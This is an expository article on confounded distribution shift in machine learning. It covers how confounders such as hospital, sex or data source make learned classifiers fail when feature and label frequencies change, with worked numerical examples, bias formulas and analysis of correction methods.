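# Confounded distribution shift over time: how changing feature frequencies break learned models

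## What a confounded distribution shift is

A confounded distribution shift is a change between a model's training data and the data it is later used on that arises through a confounder, a third variable that influences both the model's inputs and the answer it has to predict. The confounder might be the hospital a medical record came from, the gender of the person who wrote a message, or the season. A model can predict well by relying on the confounder while its relation to the inputs and the answer stays the same, but when that relation changes, the model keeps making predictions that suited the old data.

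### Training data and data in use

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that pair an input, X, with a label, Y. The input is a set of features, such as the words of a message or the pixels of a scan. The label is the correct answer, such as "smoker" or "non-smoker". Training adjusts the model until it predicts the labels of these examples well, in the hope that it will also do so for unlabelled inputs.

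The training distribution, P_train(X,Y), is how often each combination of input and label occurs in the source of the training data. The test distribution, P_test(X,Y), is how often each occurs in the data the model is used on. Textbook theory assumes that all examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Independent" means that knowing one example doesn't help predict the next, and "identically distributed" means that P_train and P_test are the same. Under these assumptions, the error on a sample kept out of training is an unbiased estimate of the error in use, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise. Because this error is an average over all examples, it can be low even when the model does badly on a small group.

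Data gathered over time violate the assumption that training data and future data come from the same distribution, because the world that produces them changes. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a spam filter that took a few years to build, by which time the spam had changed. Data from several groups violate the assumption less obviously. Records pooled from five hospitals can be i.i.d. draws from that particular mixture, but the mixture reflects who happened to supply records, and the model's users will have a different one.

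Knowing only that the two distributions differ is not much help. Suppose you have labelled records from one hospital and want to predict the labels of unlabelled records from a second. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* that the relation between features and labels could differ between the hospitals in any way, so the problem can't be solved without assuming that something stays the same. Most of the field's vocabulary consists of names for such assumptions.

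### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways, and the standard definitions, which *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets out side by side, follow from the split:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays fixed, so the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The model should still classify pedestrians as pedestrians, but it has seen few examples of them in the dark. A model that had learned the true P(Y|X) for every input would still work at night.

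**Label shift** is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays fixed. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of an infectious disease that becomes rarer through prevention, while its clinical picture in infected people stays the same. P(Y|X) generally changes under label shift, because by Bayes' rule it is proportional to P(X|Y) P(Y). A patient with the same fever is therefore less likely to be infected once infection is rare.

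**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same input calls for a different prediction. Widmer and Kubat observe in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (1996) that "mild weather" means one thing in Siberia and another in Central Africa, so the same temperature can need a different label in each place. Some definitions, including the one in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, also require P(X) to stay fixed. Others, including the one in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), do not. The looser definition is more useful for confounded shifts, where P(X) rarely stays fixed, but it makes the categories overlap because most label shifts then also count as concept shifts.

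### The confounder

These definitions describe a shift by what it does to X and Y and leave open what caused it. Often the cause is a confounder, written Z if somebody recorded it and U if nobody did:

X ← Z → Y

The arrows run from cause to effect. Z affects what the inputs look like, through P(X|Z), and how common each label is, through P(Y|Z). X and Y are therefore correlated partly because both depend on Z. In most real problems, X and Y are also linked directly, as when a disease alters a scan. Without this direct link, the features could help predict the label only by providing information about Z.

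Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, illustrate the problem with a classifier that predicts from a person's tweets whether that person smokes. Because of how the training data was collected, 90% of the women in it smoke and 50% of the men (the figures are invented). The classifier therefore gives positive weight to words that women use more than men. This is correct for people like those in the training data, where a woman probably does smoke. Suppose the classifier is then applied to new users, among whom 10% of the women smoke and still 50% of the men. Even if women and men write the same way as before, the words that women use more will push the prediction towards "smoker", which is wrong for 90% of the women.

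In the social sciences and medicine, confounding is a problem because it biases estimates of causal effects. A researcher who wants to know whether exercise improves health has to account for age, which affects both. Otherwise the estimated effect of exercise will be wrong, even if the influence of age never changes. Someone who only wants to predict health from exercise can let exercise stand in for age, as long as the link between age and health is the same next year. So for prediction, a confounder is harmless or even helpful until something about it shifts. Landeiro and Culotta borrow a technique from causal inference but state that their goal is "robust classification, not causal inference". Other methods for this problem are also judged by whether their predictions hold up, which they can do without estimating any causal effect.

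### Confounding shift and subgroup shift

Two different things can happen to a confounder, and the literature often runs them together. The joint distribution of label and confounder has two factors:

P(Y,Z) = P(Y|Z) P(Z)

Landeiro and Culotta define **confounding shift** as a change in the first factor, P(Y|Z), as in the smoking example. They give two reasons to expect it. First, labelling is expensive, so training sets are often small, and a small sample can show a link between confounder and label that the wider population lacks. Second, and more important in their view, the link itself changes over time. For example, talking about some topic on social media may suggest one political affiliation this year and the opposite one the next.

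When the confounder is the source of the data, confounding shift is called **provenance shift**. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) describe a model that detects mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites. For the training data, one site selected notes likely to contain such mentions. After deployment, the same site sends its ordinary notes, where mentions are much rarer. A model that has learned to recognise the site's style will then overestimate how common they are.

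**Subgroup shift** is a change in the second factor, the share of each subgroup, P(U), while behaviour within each subgroup, P(X,Y|U), stays the same. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues study latent subgroup shift, in which nobody recorded the subgroup. Their example is again a pair of hospitals, whose patients differ in income and other social circumstances. Poorer patients may have different patterns of illness and access to care, but poor patients at the second hospital are like those at the first and only make up a larger or smaller share of the total.

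If only the shares of the subgroups have changed, a model that takes each person's subgroup as an input stays correct, because P(Y|X,U) has not changed. In the smoking example, there would be more men and fewer women, but the rates would still be 50% and 90%, so a classifier with sex as an input would not need retraining. Under confounding shift, it would need retraining even with that input, because what it learned about women is out of date.

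There is, however, a way of seeing both as one thing. Call each combination of a label value and a confounder value a cell. Two binary variables give four cells. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that half the people in the smoking example are women, both in training and in use:

| Cell | Share in training | Share in use |
|---|---|---|
| Women who smoke | 45% | 5% |
| Women who do not smoke | 5% | 45% |
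| Men who smoke | 25% | 25% |
| Men who do not smoke | 25% | 25% |

If each cell counts as a subgroup, the confounding shift is a subgroup shift in which the first two subgroups have swapped shares. A change in the proportion of women to men would also change these four shares. Work on robust training often treats cells as groups. For instance, *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) defines its groups as every pairing of a label with a confounder value, using a framework from Sagawa and colleagues.

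A subgroup shift requires the distribution within each subgroup to stay the same. Since the label Y and the confounder Z are fixed within a subgroup, only the input X can vary, so P(X|Y,Z) must be stable. For example, women who smoke must keep writing the way they did before. This is plausible where the label and confounder together produce the features, as a disease and a scanner together produce an image. It is less plausible where the features cause the label, and over a long enough period it will fail for almost any kind of text, because language changes.

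A drawback of using cells is that, while a patient's hospital or gender may be on record when the model makes its prediction, the cell never is, because it includes the label.

### Why everything can move at once

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) compares three causal graphs that show why the standard assumptions fail here. If U affects the label only through the input (U → X → Y), a change in P(U) produces covariate shift. If U affects the input only through the label (U → Y → X), the same change produces label shift. If U affects both directly, P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) can all shift together.

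The reason is that each of the four is a weighted average over subgroups:

- P(X) = Σ P(u) P(X|u)
- P(Y) = Σ P(u) P(Y|u)
- P(X|Y) = Σ P(u|Y) P(X|Y,u)
- P(Y|X) = Σ P(u|X) P(Y|X,u)

Under subgroup shift, the last factor in each line stays fixed while the weights change, because the weights are the subgroup shares or follow from them by Bayes' rule. In the graph for covariate shift, P(Y|X,u) is the same for every subgroup, so P(Y|X), its weighted average, does not depend on the weights. With a confounder, P(Y|X,u) differs between subgroups, so changing the weights generally changes P(Y|X). P(X,Y|U) still stays fixed, but if nobody recorded U, nobody can check this or use P(X,Y|U) directly.

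A confounding shift with stable cells is a subgroup shift over cells, so the same argument applies, and the table above illustrates it. P(Y) changes because smokers fall from 70% of people to 30%. P(X) changes because the things smokers write about become rarer. P(X|Y) changes because women drop from 64% of smokers to 17%, which makes the typical smoker's vocabulary more male even though no individual smoker has changed. For a word that only women use, smokers and non-smokers alike, P(Y|X) falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

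They *can* all move, but they need not, and the cases where some of them stay put are the treacherous ones. Sheng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Interact*, measure the link between a binary label and a binary confounder by a ratio that they take from earlier work by Ding and colleagues:

α = P(Y=1|Z=1) / P(Y=1|Z=0)

In the smoking example, α falls from 1.8 to 0.2 if Z=1 stands for women. Sheng and colleagues build their test sets so that α changes while each label and each confounder value always makes up half of the data. When α is 5, five in six examples with Z=1 have the positive label, compared with one in six of the other examples. When α is 0.2, these proportions are swapped. Counting the labels and confounder values separately would therefore show no difference between the two datasets.

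In an experiment with watermarks, this kind of shift made image classifiers much worse. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained classifiers to tell dogs from cats after placing a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. They then tested them on images where half of each species had the watermark. In both datasets, half the images are dogs and half have a watermark, but the share that are watermarked dogs falls from 40% to 25%. The classifiers were scored on the probability of ranking a random image of one species correctly against a random image of the other, where 0.5 is chance. Their score fell from 0.92 on images with the original watermark frequencies to 0.79 on the balanced images. Classifiers trained on balanced images scored 0.89 on both sets, so the drop came from what the first group had learned about the watermark, not from harder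 images.

### From hidden contexts to confounding shift

The idea predates the term "confounded distribution shift". *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data* (Schlimmer and Granger, 1986) already used "concept drift" as a key term and dealt with learning when the concept may change over time. Ten years later, Widmer and Kubat described one cause, which they called hidden context. This is a condition that the learner cannot observe but that determines the right answer, so the answer changes when the condition does. In one of their cases, a system moved work from overloaded computers to idle ones. Whether a machine was overloaded depended on the mix of jobs it was running, but the system could measure only the lengths of the queues.

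A hidden context is similar to an unrecorded confounder, except that it has to change only the relation between input and label, not the inputs themselves. Widmer and Kubat also noticed that old contexts come back, as seasons do, so their algorithms stored earlier rules alongside a window of recent examples.

In the first chapter of the 2009 book on dataset shift by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Amos Storkey described six kinds of shift, none named for confounding. Landeiro and Culotta introduced the word in a 2016 conference paper and a longer 2018 article, using it for a change in P(Y|Z). Usage has varied since. Tan and colleagues use it the same way and list a change in P(Z) separately as subpopulation shift. Reddy and colleagues use "hidden confounding shift" for a change in P(U), which Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call latent subgroup shift.

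## How a change in frequencies changes the best prediction

The best prediction for an input depends on P(Y|X), the probability of each label given that input. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best prediction is the more probable label, because choosing it leads to the fewest errors. A confounder affects P(Y|X) in two ways, and different shifts change different ones.

### Splitting P(Y|X) by subgroup

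The product rule gives P(Y|X) as the weighted average over subgroups introduced earlier:

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y,u|X) = Σ P(Y|X,u) P(u|X)

The first factor, P(Y|X,u), is the prediction for someone known to belong to subgroup u. The second, P(u|X), is the probability that someone with this input belongs to u, and Bayes' rule shows what it depends on:

P(u|X) = P(X|u) P(u) / P(X)

Under subgroup shift, only the weights P(u|X) change, because they depend on the shares P(u). Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, give the example of drones built by several manufacturers. The quality of the manufacturers' work, which nobody can observe directly, affects both a drone's measurements (such as its battery mass) and how fast a drone with those measurements flies. The best estimate of speed from the measurements is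 therefore an average over levels of quality, and the weights in that average change for a new manufacturer with a different mix of quality.

Confounding shift also changes the first factor. For a confounder Z,

P(Y|X,z) = P(X|Y,z) P(Y|z) / P(X|z)

and P(Y|z) is exactly what a confounding shift alters. The second factor usually changes as well, because P(X|z) is an average over labels with P(Y|z) as the weights.

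### Simpson's paradox

A subgroup shift can reverse what a feature indicates. Suppose a model predicts whether a hospital patient will have complications from whether the patient has a fever. Nobody recorded whether the patient was on a general ward or in intensive care, where drugs that lower fever are more common. The figures are invented:

| | General ward | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who have a fever | 80% | 20% |
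| Risk of complications with a fever | 30% | 80% |
| Risk of complications without a fever | 20% | 70% |

In both places, patients with a fever have a risk 10 points higher than patients without one. Suppose half of the patients are in intensive care. Of the patients with a fever, 80% are then on the general ward, so their average risk is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80% = 40%. For patients without a fever, it is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 70% = 60%. In the pooled data, patients with a fever therefore have the lower risk. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

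A model that learns the reversed trend is correct for its training data. When the ward is unknown, a fever is evidence that the patient is on the general ward, and this outweighs the extra 10 points of risk. Suppose the hospital then uses the model on a population with only 2% of patients in intensive care. The risk is now 30.3% with a fever and 23.8% without one, so the model ranks patients in the wrong order. This happens even though the risk for each kind of patient on each ward is the same as before.

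Reddy and colleagues produced the same reversal in a simulated regression. The outcome rose with the input within every environment (a source of data with its own distribution), but a line fitted to the pooled data sloped downwards. Three methods designed for changing distributions behaved similarly.

### Omitted-variable bias

For linear regression, there is a formula for how far the confounder moves the slope. Landeiro and Culotta use it to motivate back-door adjustment, which averages the predictions for each value of the confounder. Suppose the outcome y depends on a feature x and a confounder z, and z is itself linearly related to x:

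y = β0 + β1x + β2z + ε

z = δ0 + δ1x + τ

Here ε and τ are random errors. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the regression that somebody without z would fit:

y = (β0 + β2δ0) + (β1 + β2δ1)x + (ε + β2τ)

The slope is β1 + β2δ1 instead of β1. The difference, β2δ1, is the omitted-variable bias. Here β2 is the confounder's association with the outcome at a given x, and δ1 is its association with the feature, so the bias is zero if either association is zero.

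In the hospital example, let x be 1 for a fever and z be 1 for intensive care. Then β1 is 0.1 and β2 is 0.5. When half the patients are in intensive care, 20% of patients with a fever are there, compared with 80% of those without, so δ1 is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The slope is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, which matches the fall from 60% to 40%. When only 2% of patients are in intensive care, δ1 is −0.07 and the slope is about +0.065.

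For prediction without z, β1 + β2δ1 is the best slope until β2 or δ1 changes. The mean squared error then rises by at least the squared difference between the old and new best slopes, multiplied by the variance of x. A small change in the bias therefore adds little error, and a change twice as large adds four times as much.

### A stable feature and a shifting one

The next example follows a confounding shift from start to finish. A classifier has to predict from a scan whether a patient has a disease (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0). The scan comes from one of two hospitals, Z = 1 or Z = 0. Half of the scans show the disease and half come from each hospital. The classifier has two binary features:

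- S is a visible sign of the disease. It equals Y with probability 0.75, whichever hospital took the scan.
- M is a mark left by the scanner. It equals Z with probability 0.95, whether or not the patient is ill.

Only the link between the disease and the hospital changes. It is set by one number, b, with P(Y=1|Z=1) = b and P(Y=1|Z=0) = 1 − b. At b = 0.9, the first hospital sends mostly scans of ill patients and the second mostly scans of healthy ones. At b = 0.5, the hospital carries no information about the disease, and at b = 0.1, the pattern at the two hospitals is reversed.

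M matches Y in two situations. Either the hospital matches the label and M gives the hospital correctly, or the hospital doesn't match and M gives it wrongly. The probability is therefore

P(M=Y) = 0.95b + 0.05(1 − b) = 0.05 + 0.9b

which is 0.86 at b = 0.9. The strength of each feature as evidence is its likelihood ratio, the factor by which M = 1 or S = 1 is more common among ill patients than among healthy ones. For M it is 0.86/0.14 = 6.14, and for S it is 0.75/0.25 = 3. Half of the patients are ill, so the odds start at 1 to 1. The two features are independent given Y, so the odds of disease are the product of the two ratios, with a ratio inverted if its feature is 0:

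| S | M | P(Y=1) at b = 0.9 | P(Y=1) at b = 0.5 | P(Y=1) at b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

At b = 0.9, the more probable label always equals M. When the two features disagree, the scanner's mark is stronger evidence of the label than the sign of the disease, so the best rule uses only M. Its accuracy is 0.86, compared with 0.75 for a rule that uses only S.

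| b | Accuracy of following M | Accuracy of following S | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 7/9 (about 0.78) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Following M is better than following S only while b stays above 7/9, where the two lines cross. At b = 0.9, following M is 11 points better, but at b = 0.1 it is 61 points worse. No test on data from the original mix would reveal this possible loss, because following M is the best rule for that mix.

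Someone could detect the shift without new labels by counting how often S and M agree. They agree if both match Y or neither does, which at b = 0.9 happens in 0.75 × 0.86 + 0.25 × 0.14 = 68% of cases. At b = 0.1, they agree in 32%. Counting each variable separately would not reveal the shift, because Y, Z, S and M are each 1 exactly half of the time, whatever b is.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella et al., 2021) analyses a problem of almost the same form. One feature matches the label 75% of the time in every environment, while a second matches it 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. (This corresponds to an M that always gives the hospital correctly.) The predictor with the lowest average error on the training data follows the second feature. In an environment where that feature matches the label only 10% of the time, the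 predictor is wrong 90% of the time, and its loss (half the average squared error) is 0.985. A predictor that ignores both features and always outputs the midpoint between the two labels does better, with a loss of 0.5.

The problem is a simplified version of Colored MNIST, an experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) that uses images of handwritten digits. The label is whether the digit is low or high, but the experimenters flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even perfect recognition of the shape gives only 75% accuracy. They also coloured each digit red or green so that colour predicted the label better than shape did. Neural networks trained in the usual way, by minimising the average error on all the training data, scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% after the experimenters reversed the link between colour and label. Following colour alone would give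 about 10% on the reversed images, so the networks relied mainly on colour but made some use of shape.

### Reversing the use of the confounder

The last column of the table shows that the best possible accuracy is again 0.86 at b = 0.1. M is as informative as before, but a mark from the first hospital now suggests a healthy patient, so the best rule predicts the opposite of M.

A model can make this switch without retraining if it predicts the cell (the combination of Y and Z) instead of only the label. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, assume that P(X|Y,Z) stays fixed while the frequencies of the cells change, and obtain from Bayes' rule

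P_use(y,z|x) ∝ P_train(y,z|x) × P_use(y,z) / P_train(y,z)

The sign ∝ means that the results still need rescaling so that they add up to 1. Each cell's old probability is multiplied by the factor by which the cell has become more or less common. For a scan with S = 1 and M = 1, a shift from b = 0.9 to b = 0.1 gives:

| Cell | Probability at b = 0.9 | Factor | Probability at b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
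| Ill, first hospital | 0.943 | 1/9 | 0.223 |
| Ill, second hospital | 0.006 | 9 | 0.105 |
| Healthy, first hospital | 0.035 | 9 | 0.668 |
| Healthy, second hospital | 0.017 | 1/9 | 0.004 |

Adding the two cells for ill patients gives a probability of disease of 0.95 before the shift and 0.33 after it, as in the earlier table.

Sun and colleagues defend this use of the confounder by comparing it with the use of base rates in medicine. A positive test is weaker evidence of disease in a patient from a group where the disease is rare, and a doctor who ignored this would diagnose less accurately. On their own version of Colored MNIST, they trained models on a mix with a strong link between colour and label, then tested them on 21 mixes ranging from a perfect link in one direction to a perfect link in the other. The ordinary model got steadily worse as the mix moved away from the training data,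 while models designed to ignore colour performed about equally well on every mix. The model that adapted to each new mix matched the colour-ignoring models where colour and label were unrelated and did better everywhere else, so its performance formed a U-shaped curve. The pattern was much the same for chest X-rays, with fluid around the lungs as the label and the patient's sex as the confounder.

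In the S and M example, the best possible accuracy also follows a U-shaped curve, but the bottom is flat, at 0.75 for every b between 2/9 and 7/9. In this range, M still changes the probability of disease, but never by enough to change the decision. Sun and colleagues measured how well the models ranked examples, which even weak evidence can improve.

Two conditions limit the method. First, the user must know the new mix or estimate it, as Sun and colleagues did from unlabelled images. A model adjusted for b = 0.1 when b is still 0.9 has an accuracy of 0.14, so a wrong adjustment is as harmful as failing to make a needed one. Second, the formula divides by each cell's frequency in training, so it is undefined for a cell that is absent from the training data. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025) addresses this case. It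 also assumes that P(X|Y,Z) stays fixed, and describes this as an extension of the usual label-shift assumption.

### What covariate-shift and label-shift corrections leave uncorrected

Standard corrections for a model that has got worse assume either covariate shift or label shift. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues worked out how much error each correction leaves if the real cause is a subgroup shift. They write P for the training distribution and Q for the distribution where the model is used.

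A covariate-shift correction gives more weight to training examples whose inputs are common in the new data. The quantity it estimates is still P(Y|X), because under covariate shift this equals Q(Y|X). Under subgroup shift, the difference between the two is

P(Y|X) − Q(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X,u) [P(u|X) − Q(u|X)]

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give the square of this quantity. In the hospital example, the corrected model would still predict risks of 40% with a fever and 60% without one. The true risks after the shift are 30.3% and 23.8%, so the errors are about 10 and 36 percentage points.

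A label-shift correction multiplies P(Y|X) by P(X)/Q(X) and by Q(Y)/P(Y), the factor by which the label has become more or less common. This leaves an error of

Σ P(Y|X,u) P(u|X) [P(X)/Q(X)] [Q(Y)/P(Y) − Q(u)/P(u)]

The last bracket compares the change in the label's frequency with the change in each subgroup's share. The correction treats every subgroup as if it had grown or shrunk by the same factor as the label.

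At the hospital, the share of patients with complications falls from 50% to 28.9%. Multiplying each label's predicted probability by its label factor, then rescaling so that the two probabilities add up to 100%, gives risks of 21.3% with a fever and 37.9% without. These risks are lower overall, as they should be, but the patients are still in the wrong order. With two labels, this correction multiplies every patient's odds of complications by the same number, so it can't change their order.

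The label-shift correction also fails in the S and M example, but in a different way. The two labels are equally common before and after the shift, so Q(Y)/P(Y) is 1 and only P(X)/Q(X) is left. Scans with S = 1 and M = 1 fall from 34% of all scans to 16%, so the formula multiplies 0.95 by 34/16. The resulting "probability" is about 2, which proves that the label-shift assumption is false. Rescaling would hide this error and return the original 0.95, but the correct probability is 0.33.

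Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also compared the corrections in a simulation in which one of two subgroups grew from 10% to 90% of the data. They scored each model on how well it ranked examples, with 0.5 as chance:

| Model | Score after the shift |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.69 |
| Label-shift correction with the true label frequencies | 0.68 |
| Label-shift correction with estimated label frequencies | 0.68 |
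| Covariate-shift correction | 0.33 |
| Correction with the true subgroups | 0.92 |
| Model trained on the new distribution | 0.92 |

The label-shift corrections made almost no difference, as expected, since they don't change the order of the predictions. The covariate-shift correction did worse than chance, and its score varied widely across the ten training runs. In theory, reweighting the inputs shouldn't change what a flexible model learns from unlimited data, so the poor score probably came from giving a few training examples most of the weight.

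### When the errors cancel

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues overstate the case in their 2022 preprint when they claim that both errors vanish only if there is no shift. For the covariate-shift error, P(u|X) and Q(u|X) each add up to 1 over the subgroups, so the differences between them add up to 0. Whenever some differences are positive, others are negative, and the terms partly offset each other.

With two subgroups, the error for a given input simplifies to a product:

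[P(Y|X,u1) − P(Y|X,u2)] × [P(u1|X) − Q(u1|X)]

This is zero only if the subgroups have the same risk at that input or the input says the same about subgroup membership as before. Neither is true at the hospital, so the claim holds there. With three subgroups, however, the terms can cancel completely:

| Subgroup | Share in training | Share in use | P(X=1\|u) | P(Y=1\|X=1,u) | P(Y=1\|X=0,u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
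| A | 25% | 40% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| B | 50% | 20% | 60% | 70% | 30% |
| C | 25% | 40% | 20% | 90% | 50% |

A and C are always equally common among people with the same input, and B's risk is halfway between theirs. The average risk is therefore 70% for X = 1 and 30% for X = 0, both before and after the shift. Inputs with X = 1 fall from 40% to 28% of the data, and positive labels fall from 46% to 41%. The old model still predicts the average risk for each input exactly, even though the frequencies of the subgroups, inputs and labels have all changed.

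For the label-shift error, the preprint argues that Q(u)/P(u) cannot equal Q(Y)/P(Y) in every subgroup unless nothing has changed. That is true, but the error is a sum over subgroups, and it can be zero even when the individual terms are not. Even with two subgroups, the error is zero for any input that is equally common in both among people with the same label.

The version that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues published in 2023 gives the covariate-shift expression but omits the claim that it is zero only if there is no shift. Exact cancellation is a coincidence. The preprint assumes that variables are independent only where the causal graph makes them so, and extending this assumption to the choice of hospital would rule out the example with three subgroups. Near-cancellation is harder to dismiss. If A grows to 45% and C to 35%, the old model's predictions are off by only about 1 point for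 X = 1 and 2 points for X = 0, although the subgroup that was largest has shrunk from half of the population to a fifth.

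## How training makes a model depend on the confounder

Ordinary training often makes a model depend on the confounder, even when the rest of the input is enough to predict the label. The model does this by using traces of the confounder, features that carry information about it, such as a scanner's mark or one hospital's abbreviations. Traces are often easier to learn than the real signal. Using them lowers the average error, and the examples where they lead to wrong predictions are too rare to raise it much.

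### Average loss and rare cells

The technical name for ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It adjusts the model to make the average loss on the pooled training data as small as possible, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Sorting the examples into cells gives

average loss = Σ P_train(y,z) × (average loss in cell y,z)

so each cell counts in proportion to its share of the data. Suppose the trace points to the correct label in two common cells, each with 40% of the examples, and to the wrong label in two rare cells, each with 10%. Relying more on the trace lowers the loss by 0.1 in the common cells and raises it by 0.3 in the rare ones (the figures are invented). The average then falls by 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.02, so training moves the model in that direction. If the common and rare cells later swap shares, the same change raises the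 average loss by 0.22.

### Inferring the source and applying its label rate

Tan and colleagues describe what such a model learns as two steps. They consider the part of the input that the label does not affect, such as the style of a clinical note. If X′ stands for this part, the earlier weighted average over subgroups simplifies to

P(Y|X′) = Σ P(Y|z) P(z|X′)

The factor P(z|X′), called the inference mechanism, is the probability of each source given the style. The factor P(Y|z), called the provenance mechanism, is the frequency of the label at that source. The formula assumes that the style provides no further information about the label once the source is known.

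Under provenance shift, the model still infers the source correctly but applies an outdated label rate, so getting better at recognising sources makes the problem worse. Sources are not hard to recognise. Tan and colleagues point to the "Name That Dataset" experiment, in which a classifier identified which of several collections an image came from.

Label rates can also differ between sources for reasons that have little to do with the people in the data. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, used clinical notes from two sources. Drug abuse appeared in 41.1% of the University of Washington notes, which came from patients with chronic pain, and in 19.8% of the notes from an intensive care database. Ding and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how the dataset's creators selected notes rather than to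 how common drug abuse was at each place.

### An experiment with text from several sources

Tan and colleagues tested how strongly ERM makes a model depend on the confounder. They used the same 4,405 clinical notes, another 16,282 clinical texts labelled by whether the patient died, and 51,847 texts labelled for hate speech. In each collection, the confounder was the source of the text.

They controlled the link between label and source through the ratio α introduced earlier. All the training data had log10 α = −0.6, which makes positive labels about four times as common in one source. The test sets ranged from −1 to 1. Half of the examples always had a positive label and half always came from each source, so α fixes both label rates:

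| log10 α | Positive labels in source 1 | Positive labels in source 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9% | 91% |
| −0.6 (training) | 20% | 80% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 (reversed) | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 91% | 9% |

The score was worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. A trained model's accuracy within a cell does not depend on how common the cell is, so this score can vary with α only if the groups are broader than cells (for example, all the texts from one source).

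Worst-group accuracy on data with the training α was high early in training, but on reversed data it rose slowly or even fell as training continued. Tan and colleagues also tested whether stopping training at the right moment would help. They searched for the best checkpoint (a saved state of the model) using the reversed data itself, which a real developer wouldn't have, but no checkpoint came close to the accuracy on data with the training α. With the usual way of choosing a checkpoint, worst-group accuracy on reversed data was 0.83 for drug abuse, 0.51 for hate speech and 0.37 for mortality, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

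Accuracy on familiar data did not predict accuracy after the shift. Across five training runs that differed only in random seed, models with similar scores on familiar data had quite different scores on reversed data. Five runs per collection are too few to rule out a weak relation, but they show that a model can score well on familiar data without scoring well on reversed data.

The α of the test data predicted worst-group accuracy much better. A straight-line fit against log α had an R² of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97 in the three collections, where 1 would mean that every point lies on the line. Much of this fit follows from how accuracy is calculated. If the groups are sources, the accuracy on each source is an average of the model's accuracy on positive and negative examples, weighted by the label rate. Only the weights change with α, and over this range the label rate is nearly linear in log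 α. The slope is still informative because it is steeper for a model that depends more on the source. In real use, the language within each cell may also change, and then the line may not hold.

The results were similar when the confounder was sex, race or genre instead of the source. But all of these experiments used two labels, two confounder values and a single training α, so they always measured the shift from the same starting point.

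### Why a sufficient signal does not prevent the dependence

In these texts, the signal may not be enough to predict every label, so a model has a reason to use the source as well. Earlier theory also explained why a model would use a trace much simpler than the signal. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why models depend on a trace when neither explanation applies. They studied tasks in which the signal determines the label exactly, a linear classifier can use the signal, and the trace matches the label only most of the time.

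In the simplest such task, the signal equals the label, which is 1 or −1, and the trace has two possible values. When plotted, the examples fall on the four corners of a rectangle. A max-margin classifier draws the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two labels. Here that boundary depends only on the signal, however strongly the trace and the label are correlated. So correlation alone does not explain a model's dependence on the trace, and Nagarajan and colleagues identified two further causes.

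Nagarajan and colleagues call one of them **geometric skew**. They observed that a max-margin classifier needs larger weights to separate more examples, because real signals vary from example to example. Separating all the examples by the signal alone requires weights of size ‖w_all‖, while separating only the few in the rare cells requires much smaller weights, of size ‖w_min‖. A classifier therefore needs less total weight if it uses the trace for the common cells and adds a small correction for the rare ones. Max-margin classifiers have the smallest weights that separate the data by a fixed margin, so they use the trace.

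With r = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ and a trace that is 1 or −1, the weight on the trace satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_trace ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the trace of an example in a common cell then lowers its score by at least 1.6. If the classifier got the example right by a margin of 1, it now gets it wrong by at least 0.6. If r is 1, the upper bound is 0 and the dependence disappears.

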